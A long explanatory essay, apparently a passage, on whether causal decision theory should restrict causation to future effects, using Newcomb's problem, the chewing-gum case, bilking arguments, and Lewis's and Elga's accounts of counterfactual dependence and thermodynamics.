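# Should causation in decision theory be limited to effects on the future?

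## Newcomb's problem, two decision rules and causal graphs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when she is uncertain how each would turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT), one of its two main rules, ranks acts by the value of what the agent expects them to cause. People who apply CDT usually assume that an act can cause only later events, an assumption called the temporal restriction. Most choices don't require thinking about this restriction. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella cares only about future rain.

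Whether causation should be limited to effects on the future matters when a choice is correlated with something that has already happened. Suppose that a predictor acted yesterday on a forecast of what an agent will choose today, and that such forecasts are nearly always right. Does today's choice cause what the predictor did yesterday, and does the answer change what the agent should do? Anyone who says that the choice is a cause accepts backward causation, in which the effect is earlier than the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* distinguishes this from time travel, since only time travel involves a causal loop.

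Paul Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, gave "an arbitrary time bias" as one of his reasons for rejecting the causal approach outright. One can also take the complaint seriously but keep CDT, by asking whether the bias is really part of it.

### The two boxes

According to *Thought experiment 14* (Edmonds 2025), the physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in 1960. It became well known among philosophers after Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. She knows all this, and knows enough about the predictor's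 record to think the forecast "almost certainly" correct.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Both choices have defenders. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the forecast was, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. Edmonds, for years a two-boxer, illustrates this by imagining that the far side of the opaque box is glass and that a friend stands behind it. The friend can see whether the million is there, and in either case would surely advise taking both. The argument for taking one box rests on the predictor's record. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.

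People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Nozick found that the people he asked split almost equally, and each half tended to think the other was silly. Edmonds reports that when the *Guardian* put the problem to its readers in 2016, 53.5% of the 31,854 who voted chose one box.

### Two rules for ranking acts

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the main rival of CDT, ranks acts by the expected value of the world conditional on the agent's doing them. Richard Jeffrey gave the rule its standard form in 1965. As Armendt writes it out, the value of an act A is

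V(A) = Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A) × V(A & Cᵢ)

The Cᵢ are the ways things may turn out, described so that exactly one of them is true. P(Cᵢ | A) is the agent's conditional probability for Cᵢ given A, which is how confident she would be of Cᵢ if she learned that she does A. V(A & Cᵢ) is the value she places on doing A when Cᵢ is true. The formula contains no causal terms, and an act scores well if learning that she had done it would be good news.

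David Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, objected that this commends "managing the news" about matters over which the agent has no control. His own rule has a different set of weights:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K), summed over every K

Each K is a dependency hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, such a hypothesis fully specifies whether and how her present acts would causally affect each thing she cares about. P(K) is her credence in that hypothesis, and V(A & K) is the value of doing A if the hypothesis is true. Because P(K) is an unconditional probability, it is the same for every act, so any evidence her act might provide about which K is true does not affect the comparison.

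Put Newcomb's problem through both formulas, letting a dollar count as one unit of value and taking the predictor to be right 99% of the time about people who make either choice. On EDT the sums are

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and one box wins by $979,000. The predictor need not be anywhere near so good. With these prizes EDT favours one box as soon as the accuracy passes 50.05%.

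For CDT on its usual reading there are two dependency hypotheses to consider: the million is in the box whatever the agent does, or it is absent whatever she does. Let p be her credence that it is there. Then

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p. The predictor's 99% accuracy doesn't affect this difference, and most causal theorists say the same about a predictor who never errs. They answer the complaint that their advice leaves people poor by saying that the game rewards irrationality. Some add that a person who expected the game should make herself a one-boxer beforehand, though taking one box would still be a mistake once the boxes were in front of her.

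That calculation assumes that the contents of the box do not depend on the choice. The assumption comes from the list of hypotheses, not from Lewis's formula. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of a closely related version of CDT, the act does not change the probability of each prediction "because the prediction occurs prior to the act". This reasoning relies on the temporal restriction.

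Other cases in the same literature do not depend on timing in this way. In one, two players who think exactly alike sit in separate rooms, and each must choose whether to cooperate. Each player's choice is good evidence of the other's, but according to the encyclopedia, neither causes the other because the players have no contact. Dropping the temporal restriction would not by itself create a causal link between their choices.

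### Graphs, interventions and screening off

Causal graphs make it easier to see what the premise does. A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, with no path of arrows that leads back to where it started. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the version that decision theorists mostly use. *Decision theory*, a 2009 post on the web forum LessWrong, explains it with a beach. The season affects whether the day is sunny, and sunshine together with the day of the week affects how many people come. Each node carries a probability for each of its values given the values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

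P(season, day, sun, crowd) = P(season) × P(day) × P(sun | season) × P(crowd | sun, day)

An intervention sets a variable from outside, removing the arrows into that variable and leaving the rest of the graph alone. To work out how many people would have come last Wednesday had it been sunny, we hold the day at Wednesday, set the sun node to "sunny", remove the factor P(sun | season), and compute the crowd from the remaining factors. Unlike learning that Wednesday was sunny, setting the sun node to "sunny" gives us no reason to think that the season was summer, because the arrow from season to sun is gone.

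Screening off is a relation between probabilities. C screens off A from B when, once C is known, learning A no longer changes the probability of B:

P(B given A and C) = P(B given C)

On the beach, sunshine screens off the season from the crowd. Someone who knows that the sun is out gains nothing further from the calendar month, because in this graph the season acts on the crowd only through the weather. The same equation holds when C is a common cause of A and B and nothing else connects them. The two may rise and fall together, yet for anyone who already knows C, neither is a clue to the other. (Whether such patterns can reveal the direction of the arrows is a separate matter; so far the person drawing the graph supplies it.)

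In these terms, CDT treats a choice as an intervention on the node for the agent's act. Gallow notes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that versions of CDT built this way hold fixed every variable except the choice and what it influences. The act is the standard target of the intervention, but the LessWrong post considers other nodes that an agent might set instead, including one for the output of a computation.

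### One arrow

The usual graph of Newcomb's problem starts with the agent's character and state of mind on the day of the forecast. Arrows run from these to the forecast and to her choice. The forecast fixes the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the choice together fix the payout. Intervening on the choice removes the arrow leading to it but doesn't change the probability of the forecast, so taking both boxes again has a $1,000 advantage.

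If we redraw the problem with an arrow from the choice to the forecast, and that arrow accounts for the 99% accuracy, the result is still a proper causal graph. It has no loop, since no arrows lead from the forecast back to the choice, and the definition of a causal graph doesn't require causes to come before their effects. An intervention on the choice removes only the arrows pointing into it, so the new arrow remains.

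Lewis's formula can take the change in its stride. As Gallow explains, a dependency hypothesis in Lewis's sense specifies what the chances would be under each available act. The agent is now sure of a single one: if she took one box the chance of the million would be 99%, and if she took both it would be 1%. With P(K) = 1,

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

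These figures match EDT's exactly. The payoffs, the predictor's track record and the decision rule are unchanged, but changing one arrow in the causal graph has reversed the recommendation.

She would not have to be sure that the arrow is real. Suppose she gives it credence r and the remaining credence to the view that the contents are independent of her choice. If the arrow is real, taking one box is better by $979,000; if it is not, taking both is better by $1,000. On CDT, taking one box then has the higher expected value whenever r exceeds 1,000/980,000, or roughly one in a thousand. So a two-boxer who follows Lewis's formula has to be almost certain that there is no backward causation in this case, rather than merely think it unlikely. She could be that certain if she held that "cause" by its meaning excludes earlier effects, which would make r zero.

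People who disagree about Newcomb's problem agree that the arrow would settle it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has proposed his own decision theory, points out that there is "no controversy" about taking one box if the predictor watches the choice first and fills the box afterwards. That game has the same graph as the redrawn problem and differs only in the dates attached to its nodes. Leslie (1991) wrote that there would be "no paradox" if people knew that one-boxing caused the earlier forecast. The philosopher Huw Price told Edmonds that everyone agrees on one box "if we can affect what the predictor did". Edmonds realized that his own two-boxing rested on the assumption that causes precede their effects, and he gave it up after his conversations with Price.

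This agreement is conditional and isn't evidence that the arrow exists. A two-boxer can accept Leslie's remark but add that nobody knows any such thing. She can also say that the redrawn graph depicts a different game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the essential feature of all such cases as an inferior act's correlation with a good state that the act "does not causally promote". If that absence of causation is part of the problem, the redrawn version is no longer Newcomb's. But the story as people usually tell it includes only the date of the prediction and the predictor's record of success, and readers infer the absence of causation.

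Definitions of CDT differ on whether they limit an act's effects to the future. *Causal decision theories*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, has the agent imagine the universe as it is when she acts, change only her physical act, and run the laws of physics forwards, so the temporal restriction is part of the theory. Under Lewis's formula, the restriction applies only if whoever uses the formula adopts it when deciding what depends on what.

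### The chewing-gum case

It would be too quick to conclude that a strong enough correlation earns an arrow. Yudkowsky's paper contains a medical case that shows the danger. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. Researchers then test for a gene and publish the death rates separately:

| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
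|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Without the gene | 8% | 11% |

In both rows the people who chew do better. The gene makes its carriers more likely both to get abscesses and to chew gum. Chewers die more often overall because more of them carry the gene, even though the gum gives some protection.

The overall figures of 90% and 10% come from the earlier study and cannot be averages of the rates in the table, since any average for chewers must fall between 8% and 89%. But the table's rates can still produce the reversal. If 95% of chewers and only 5% of non-chewers carried the gene, the overall death rates would be about 85% for chewers and 15% for non-chewers.

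An agent who does not know whether she has the gene, and who applies EDT to those totals, will not chew the gum. According to CDT she should chew, because if her credence that she carries the gene is q, chewing lowers her risk of death by 10q + 3(1 − q) percentage points, which is always at least three. As with the two boxes, the act that brings a small, certain gain is also very bad news. Adding an arrow from chewing to the gene would again make CDT agree with EDT, but almost nobody wants to add it, because the agent had her genes long before she chewed any gum. If doctors decided by coin toss who was to chew, carriers would be about equally common among chewers and non-chewers.

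Defenders of EDT have a reply that needs no arrow. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who examines herself can often detect the common cause, or its traces in what she believes and wants, before she acts. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the felt urge that might betray a gene. Someone who notices a craving for gum already has the bad news, and giving in to the craving tells her nothing more about her genes. In the two-box game, if her beliefs and desires produce both the choice and the forecast, and she knows what they are, then

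P(forecast of one box given her choice and her beliefs and desires) = P(forecast of one box given her beliefs and desires)

Her choice is then no longer evidence about the box, and EDT too favours taking both. The argument assumes that the agent has considerable self-knowledge. Lewis replied that some agents lack it, and Horwich that a person may know what she believes and wants without knowing how these produce her choice. Simon Huttegger, who has defended a form of the reconciliation, accepts that the two rules can still differ when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. A predictor with a record good enough to make the problem interesting may well know more than she does.

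Under the temporal restriction, chewing gum does not cause the gene, because the gene came first. For the same reason, the choice does not cause the forecast. Anyone who wants an arrow from choice to forecast but none from gum to gene therefore needs a difference between the cases other than timing. One candidate is whether the correlation persists when people take it into account in deciding what to do. Readers of the second study may start chewing gum for their health, and carriers of the gene will be no more common among these new chewers than among anyone else. The predictor, however, has succeeded with people who knew about it and took it into account when choosing.

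## The view that only later events count as effects

Philosophers have defended at least four claims that could each be called the temporal restriction, some about causation and some about how to deliberate.

| Name | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The word "cause" applies only to events earlier than their effects | A coherent description of a cause that comes after its effect |
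| Factual claim | Causes in our world always come before their effects, though they might not have | One real case of backward causation |
| Fixed-past rule | An agent who is deciding what to do should treat everything earlier than her act as settled | A choice in which she has good reason not to |
| No-signal rule | She should also treat as settled any simultaneous event that no signal from her can reach | Good reason not to, for an event such as a twin's choice in another room |

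One can hold some of these claims without the others. A physicist who thinks backward causation makes sense but never happens accepts the factual claim and rejects the definition. Neither the factual claim nor the definition has any bearing on what to do without CDT's premise that an agent should weigh only what her act causes.

### Reasons for the restriction

David Hume gave the definition its classic form in 1748, when he described a cause as "an object followed by another", with similar objects always followed by similar ones. He did not write that the second object had to come later in time, but readers have always taken him to mean this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on backward causation. Immanuel Kant held that we can know without any evidence from experience that causes come before their effects.

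Including dates in the definition helps tell cause from effect when each seems to depend on the other. Suppose a severe frost last night was both sufficient and necessary for the ice on a lake this morning. Then without the frost there would have been no ice, but it also seems right that without the ice there would have been no frost. The obvious remaining difference is that the frost came first. Anyone who leaves dates out of the definition has to find another difference between them.

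Read strictly, Hume's definition also excludes causes that are simultaneous with their effects. *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) discusses a looser version that the philosopher Michael Dummett defended in 1954. Hume only stipulates the restriction, but Dummett offers a reason for it. He thought of a cause as something that starts a process. It is simultaneous with its immediate effect and earlier than its remote effects, which lie further along the process. A later event cannot be the immediate cause of an earlier one, because the two are not simultaneous. It cannot be a remote cause either, because it cannot have started the process that led to the earlier event.

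Everyday experience supports the factual claim, and so do some theories of time. Presentists hold that only present events exist, and growing-block theorists hold that past and present events exist but future ones do not yet. On either theory, when the predictor made the forecast, no future event existed for it to depend on. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has warned that anyone who allows causation in both directions must abandon the picture of "the past generating the future". According to the encyclopedia, backward causation requires eternalism, the theory that past, present and future events are equally real. Many philosophers accept eternalism, so the argument from theories of time makes the factual claim depend on another open dispute.

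The radio programme Philosophy Talk offers an informal evolutionary argument for the fixed-past rule. A mutant organism that spent time and energy trying to influence the past would probably not survive for long. This helps explain why people find the rule obvious. But our ancestors evolved without reliable predictors around them, so the argument is weak evidence about what to do when a predictor has filled the boxes.

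People also defend the rule by saying that nobody can change the past. Nobody can change the future either, if changing it means making it different from what it will be. A cause helps to make the future what it will be, and defenders of backward causation claim only that a later event might similarly help to make the past what it was.

### The dominance argument

Two-boxers usually argue from dominance. The reference article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

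The simplest dominance principle forbids choosing an act if another act does better in every possible state of the world. Both sides reject it. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells explain why with the case of a moviegoer who has parked her car. A man tells her he will leave her windshield alone if she pays him $10 and smash it if she doesn't, and she has every reason to believe him. A new windshield costs $1,000. Whether the windshield is going to be intact or broken when she returns, she does better by keeping her $10. But it would be absurd not to pay, because whether the windshield gets broken depends on whether she pays.

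Two-boxers therefore restrict the principle to states that the agent knows she does not influence. Spencer and Wells call such a state causally act-independent. Writing A □→ S for "if she did A, S would hold", the condition for a state S is that she knows, for every act A open to her,

S if and only if (A □→ S)

The argument for taking both boxes then has three premises:

1. If one act does better than another in every one of a set of causally act-independent states that covers all the possibilities, it is irrational to choose the other.
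2. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more if the million is there, and $1,000 more if it is not.
3. The agent knows that her choice has no influence on whether the million is there.

The arithmetic in premise 2 is beyond dispute, and the temporal restriction supports premise 3. Anyone who accepts the definition can infer premise 3 just from the fact that the predictor acted yesterday. Premise 3 also follows from the factual claim, but only if the agent knows that claim to be true. With the usual prizes, even a tiny credence in backward causation makes CDT favour taking one box.

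A defender of the fixed-past rule can avoid the question of causation by replacing "states she does not influence" with "states already settled when she acts". This version also handles the car park correctly, because the damage would come after the decision. But suppose the man is good at predicting whether people will pay, and he smashed the windshield in the morning if he expected her to refuse in the evening. Under the revised rule, she should now keep her $10. If his predictions are right 99% of the time, people who pay lose $20 on average and people who refuse lose $990. Whether the change in timing justifies the change in advice is the same question that Newcomb's problem raises.

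None of these three claims covers the twins who think alike and choose in separate rooms. In their game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the prisoner's dilemma, both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, yet each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The dominance argument against cooperating assumes that neither twin influences the other. The timing of their choices doesn't always rule out influence, because one twin might choose an hour after the other, and a later choice could be an effect of an earlier one. In special relativity, two events too far apart for light to pass between them also have no order in time that all observers share, so a rule about "earlier" events would apply differently to such a pair depending on the observer.

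The no-signal rule is meant for cases like this, and it is based on the idea that influence needs something to carry it. A two-boxer could make this idea her basic principle and derive the fixed-past rule from it by arguing that no signal travels into the past. She would then be relying on a claim about how influence works rather than on when events happen. A one-boxer could reply that the twins' choices are linked without any signal, and that the question is whether an agent should ignore such a link.

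Some two-boxers, including Spencer and Wells, reject premise 1. They imagine a reliable predictor called the Frustrater and an agent who must choose between box A, box B and an envelope containing $40. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so the expected values she assigns to them must add up to $100. According to CDT, at least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, which is better than the envelope. But whichever box she takes will probably be empty, and Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. They then develop the case into a counterexample to premise 1 and argue for two-boxing in another way.

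The Frustrater also made its prediction yesterday. If the agent's choice influenced the prediction, CDT itself would recommend the envelope, because taking either box would tend to make that box empty.

### What the founding texts assume

The papers that set up this debate do not define influence in terms of time. In 1969, Nozick used "influence" and "affect" more or less interchangeably and admitted that he had not explained them. He excluded backward influence in a note, adding that for some choices it might be the only way to defend refusing to use the dominance principle. So he assumed that influence runs forward in time and left open what would follow if it did not.

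Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave CDT one of its first precise statements in 1978. As Dorst sets it out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) × D(Sᵢ)

where D(Sᵢ) is how desirable the agent finds Sᵢ. They called a state causally independent of the choice between A and B when it would hold if she did A if and only if it would hold if she did B. Neither the formula nor the definition contains a date. Time comes in when they explain how to read the arrow. The agent is to imagine a world that matches ours at the moment of choice except in her own decision-making, and that unfolds from there by physical law. The contents of the box are then the same whichever act she imagines.

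Lewis took a similar approach in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), where he described his kind of expected utility as defined by causal dependence, credence and value, without reference to before and after. He also wrote that two-boxers rely on ordinary counterfactuals and disregard backtracking ones. A backtracking counterfactual is a statement that if a later event had been different, an earlier one would have been different too, such as "if she had taken one box, the predictor would have put the million in". For the distinction he cited his theory of counterfactuals, which derives the direction of dependence from facts about how the world is arranged. Price and Liu point out that "backtracking" is ambiguous here. The statement about the predictor goes back in time, but the two sides disagree about whether it also goes from effect to cause.

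Lewis's informal argument depends more on the timing of events than his formula does. He answered the complaint that two-boxers end up poor by saying that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million", since there was no million by the time two-boxers chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody would think the irrational choice caused the reward.

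Lewis also looked for a version of this answer that one-boxers would have to accept, but he found none. In such a version, the predictor would leave a million only for people who make the choice that is irrational according to EDT, so one-boxers would have to admit that a predictor can enrich the irrational. But this game is contradictory, because once the agent believes that a certain choice goes with the million, that choice is good news and EDT recommends it. He concluded that the argument was "a standoff".

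Other critics accept two-boxers' counterfactuals but question whether they justify taking both boxes. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, the only aim that could justify an agent who has decided to take both boxes is to get more than she would if she took one. The paper objects that such an aim can justify an act only if, together with her beliefs, it produces an aim she can state without the word "would". Hers does not, because she expects to leave with $1,000. A two-boxer will probably see no reason to accept that requirement.

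### The bilking argument

Max Black tried in 1956 to show that backward causation is impossible. His argument takes its name from an old word for cheating. Suppose that Houdini predicts how a coin will land a minute before anyone tosses it, and is nearly always right. Someone might then say that the toss causes the prediction. Black's reasoning against this goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a later event A, the toss, causes an earlier event B, the prediction.
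2. Wait until B has happened, and observe it.
3. Before A can happen, step in. Leave the coin alone, or lay it down with the opposite face up.
4. B has now happened without the cause that it was supposed to have.
5. Since anyone could do this on any occasion, B does not depend on A, and A is not its cause.

According to the encyclopedia's entry on backward causation, the last step does not follow. If somebody prevents a toss, that toss caused nothing, but tosses may still cause predictions when nobody interferes. The same is true of forward causation: we can prevent one cause of a fire and find that something else has started it. This reply works for a single trial. But if people repeatedly intervened and Houdini kept making the same predictions at the same rate, the correlation would disappear, and so would the reason to believe that tosses influence predictions.

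Another reply denies step 3, holding that if A really causes B, anyone who tries to prevent A after B has happened will fail. This is hard to believe about coins, but easier to believe about physical processes that nobody can control.

In Newcomb's problem the agent can't reach step 3. The box is opaque, so she can't find out what the predictor did and then choose the opposite.

### Dummett's dancing chief

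Dummett gave his main answer to arguments of this kind in his 1964 paper "Bringing About the Past". He describes a tribe whose young men prove themselves by hunting lions. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days coming home, and observers go with them to report on their courage. The chief dances for all six days to make the young men brave. The hunt is over by the last two days, but he keeps dancing so that they will have been brave.

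One objection is that the young men either were brave or were not, so the dancing is either unnecessary or useless. Dummett answered that the same reasoning would make it pointless to take shelter in an air raid, since a person either will be killed or will not. We reject that argument about the future, and it is no better when we apply it to the past.

The other objection is a form of bilking. Ask the chief to wait until the observers have returned and reported that the young men were cowards, and then to dance. Several things might happen:

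- He dances, and keeps doing so on later occasions, though the young men had been cowards each time. The correlation between dancing and bravery then breaks down.
- He tries to dance, but something always stops him. Dancing is then not fully in his power.
- He dances, and it turns out that the observers had lied or made a mistake. The correlation survives and he can dance when he likes, but he cannot rely on such reports without regard to whether he is going to dance.

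Dummett concluded that nobody can consistently hold all three of these claims: that doing A makes an earlier event E more likely, that she can do A whenever she chooses, and that she can know whether E happened independently of whether she intends to do A. The bilking argument needs the third claim, which Dummett denies in his reply. If the chief gives up the idea that he can check on the hunt first, he can go on believing that his dance works and that he can perform it. We already think this way about the future, since nobody expects to know whether she will catch a train independently of whether she intends to go to the station.

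Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that the concept of bringing about the past is no more problematic than that of bringing about the future. But he argues that Dummett conceded too much, because the idea makes sense without any limit on what the agent knows.

The chief's position may be coherent, but he has to give up a great deal to hold it, since he must distrust witnesses who were there. An agent facing the two boxes has nothing comparable to give up. Coherence is not evidence, though, and so far she has only a correlation. Still, bilking can separate her case from the chewing-gum case without relying on dates. Doctors who tested people for the gene before deciding who was to chew could break the link between gum and gene. The predictor's record consists of people who chose without knowing what was in the box, and nobody in the story has tried checking the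 box first and then deciding what the person is to choose.

In a simpler case from his 1954 paper, Dummett imagines that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill. This goes on for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. He thought it would then be rational to keep saying "Click!" so that nobody would have sent him a bill the day before. But he denied in the same paper that causes can come after their effects, so he called the connection "quasi-causal". Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for saying the word, which turns the case into a Newcomb problem because he is tuppence better off keeping quiet, whatever is in the envelope.

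Here Dummett accepts the definition and rejects the fixed-past rule. He later said that if someone wants to know whether it makes any sense to act for the sake of the past, "it's a cheat to fob him off" with facts about how we use the word "cause". Price has since made this a general challenge to CDT. The complaint seems fair against anyone who relies on the definition alone, because even if the definition implies that saying "Click!" is not a cause, it doesn't settle whether to say it.

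### Mackie's seer

In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, J. L. Mackie (1977) called the predictor the seer and the agent the player, and reduced the large prize to $10,000 because a million might be "a blessing or a curse". The smaller prize makes it easier to rely on the claim that the choice does not influence the forecast. If the seer is right 99% of the time, taking one box is better by $8,800 on average if the choice influences the forecast, and worse by $1,000 if it does not. According to CDT, the player should then take both boxes unless her credence in backward causation is above 1,000/9,800, or about 10%.

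According to Price and Liu, Mackie went into more detail than Nozick about the possibility that causation in the game does not run in the usual way. His paper cites a chapter of his earlier book, *The Cement of the Universe*. Uchii (2000) notes in *Wes Salmon's Causality* that Mackie analysed causal priority in that book in terms of fixity. An event is fixed, roughly, once it or something sufficient for it has happened. If one event was already fixed while another was still open, the open one did not cause the fixed one.

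Although this test doesn't require causes to come before their effects, it usually gives the same answers as a rule that does, because events are fixed by the time they happen. When the player sits down, the contents of the box are fixed. If her choice is still open, it cannot cause them, as the two-boxer's argument assumes. But if something sufficient for her choice already existed when the seer made his forecast, her choice was fixed before the contents were. The test then gives no reason to deny that the choice influenced the contents. The seer has been right about everyone so far, which gives the player some reason to suspect that her choice was fixed in this way.

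## The view that physics fixes the direction of causation

Some philosophers accept the temporal restriction only as a factual claim and explain it by how our universe happens to be arranged. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, compares the direction of causation with the difference between up and down. In Aristotle's physics, rocks fall because space itself has a centre. We now explain their fall by the Earth's gravity and no longer think space has a downward direction of its own.

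The direction of causation needs explaining because the basic laws of motion do not give it one. If the motions of some colliding balls obey Newton's laws, so do the same motions in reverse. Yet people can affect the future and apparently cannot affect the past. They also know far more about the past than about the future. *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Dorr 2006) lists this difference alongside the one in causation. Philosophers who look to physics hope to explain both differences in the same way.

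### Lewis and small miracles

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, tried to derive the direction of causation from facts about our world. On his approach, one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second, setting aside backtracking counterfactuals. He could not exclude those simply because they go from later events to earlier ones, since that would have assumed the temporal restriction. He needed a theory of counterfactuals that does not mention before and after, but still implies that if someone had acted differently, the future would have been different and the past much the same.

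In his theory, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible world most like ours among those in which A is true. The philosopher Kit Fine objected in 1975 that this gives the wrong answer about Richard Nixon and the nuclear button. It seems true that pressing it would have led to a nuclear war. But a devastated world is very unlike ours, and a world in which he pressed the button and nothing came of it would be much more like it. Lewis replied that some similarities matter more than others. In Heitmann's summary, he ranked them as follows:

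1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of our laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that exactly matches our world as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Make the rest match approximately (this may count for little or nothing).

In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, Elga explains the ranking with the case of Gretta, who cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. Suppose that the laws are deterministic, so that the complete state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. To work out what would have happened if she had not cracked the egg, we need to compare three worlds.

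| World without the cracking | Violation of law | Exact match with our world |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | None | At no time |
| Violation shortly before 8:00 | Small | Until the violation |
| Violation at 8:05 | Very large, according to Lewis | From the violation onwards |

The world with no violation ranks low in similarity to the actual world because, under determinism, a difference at 8:00 requires differences at all other times. In the next world, a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain shortly before 8:00, and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. Lewis called a violation of this size a small miracle. Everything before it is exactly as it was in the actual world.

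A world that differs from ours until 8:05 and matches it from then on seems to need a much larger miracle. By 8:05 there is egg stuck to the pan, Gretta remembers cracking it, and a neighbour may have filmed her. Lewis thought a miracle would have to produce all these traces separately, in many places and materials at once. Since the ranking puts avoiding large miracles first, the world with the small early miracle is closest. Its future differs from ours, but its past is the same except for a brief transition just before 8:00.

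So the direction of dependence comes from a difference in the traces before and after an event. An event usually leaves many traces afterwards, each enough to establish that it happened, but has few or no such traces beforehand. Lewis considered this a contingent fact. According to Elga, Lewis put no time asymmetry into the analysis itself because he was unwilling to rule out backward causation in advance.

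The same reasoning supports taking both boxes. A small miracle in the agent's brain just before she reaches out is enough to change her choice, and it leaves yesterday's forecast and the contents of the box unchanged.

### The egg that nobody cracked

Elga argues that Lewis was wrong about the third world, because a small miracle at 8:05 is enough to produce it. His argument applies the physics of heat to the egg:

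1. Take the exact state of the world at 8:05 and run the laws backwards. The egg uncooks, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it, and together they throw it back up into its shell.
2. This takes extremely precise coordination among the molecules. Nearly all the other molecular arrangements that would look the same at 8:05 lack it.
3. Now shift a few molecules in the pan and run the laws backwards from there. These molecules bump into their neighbours in slightly different ways, the disturbance spreads to the air, and the waves never form.
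4. The egg therefore stays in the pan. Further back in time it cools, and further back still it is rotten.

In this history, read in the usual direction of time, some rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, slowly became fresh, and warmed up in time for 8:05. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's film came about through equally improbable coincidences, and both are misleading. Lewis had assumed that a world in which nobody cracked the egg would contain no traces of cracking until the miracle put them there, but in Elga's world the traces already exist.

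Elga presents it as empirically plausible, not as a theorem, that a small, local change is enough in such processes. Whether this is true depends on how strongly the parts of a system interact. Shattering glass, boiling water and milk mixing into coffee should all behave like the egg, so the problem is not limited to an unusual case.

If he is right, Lewis's ranking gives no reason to prefer the early-miracle world to the late-miracle world. This is a serious problem for any version of CDT that relies on the ranking. In the late-miracle world, Gretta has a cooked egg at 8:05 although she never cracked it. An agent who used such worlds to judge what would happen if she refrained from an act could not conclude that her acts make any difference to the future.

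Heitmann also objects that if a counterfactual is true only when its consequent holds in all the closest worlds, most counterfactuals are false. For example, it seems obvious that a cup of hot tea would get colder if someone put it in the freezer. But even among the closest worlds where someone does this, there are a few in which the molecules are arranged so that heat flows from the freezer into the tea. A rule of ignoring rare worlds would remove these exceptions, but it would also exclude the worlds that Lewis needs, because worlds with trustworthy traces of the past are rare among all those that look like ours at a given moment.

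In *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences*, Dunn defends Lewis by adding a criterion to the ranking, one that counts the laws of the special sciences as well as the fundamental laws. Dunn argues that the second law of thermodynamics is a special-science law. Rotten eggs that become fresh break that law, so Elga's world is no longer close to ours. Another repair is to treat the hypothesis that the universe began in a highly ordered state as a law. That change brings Lewis's theory close to the one that the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer developed.

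### Albert and Loewer on the beginning of the universe

Albert and Loewer describe the world at two levels. A microstate specifies the position and motion of every particle, while a macrostate specifies only large-scale features such as temperatures, pressures and the shapes of visible objects. The entropy of a macrostate measures how large a range of microstates is compatible with it. Ice cubes in warm water have lower entropy than the lukewarm water they turn into, because the range of microstates compatible with them is far smaller.

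Suppose we find half-melted ice cubes in a flask and treat every microstate consistent with what we see as equally likely. Nearly all of these microstates lead to more melting later, as we expect. But because the laws work equally well in both directions of time, nearly all of them also imply that the ice was more melted earlier. The same reasoning about the Earth implies that fossils almost certainly formed by chance as rocks ground against each other, and that the animals they appear to come from never existed.

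Albert avoids this conclusion by applying the assumption of equal likelihood to the beginning of the universe instead of the present. His and Loewer's theory has three parts:

- the dynamical laws, which they usually take to be deterministic
- the Past Hypothesis, according to which the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy
- a probability distribution that is uniform over the microstates compatible with that beginning

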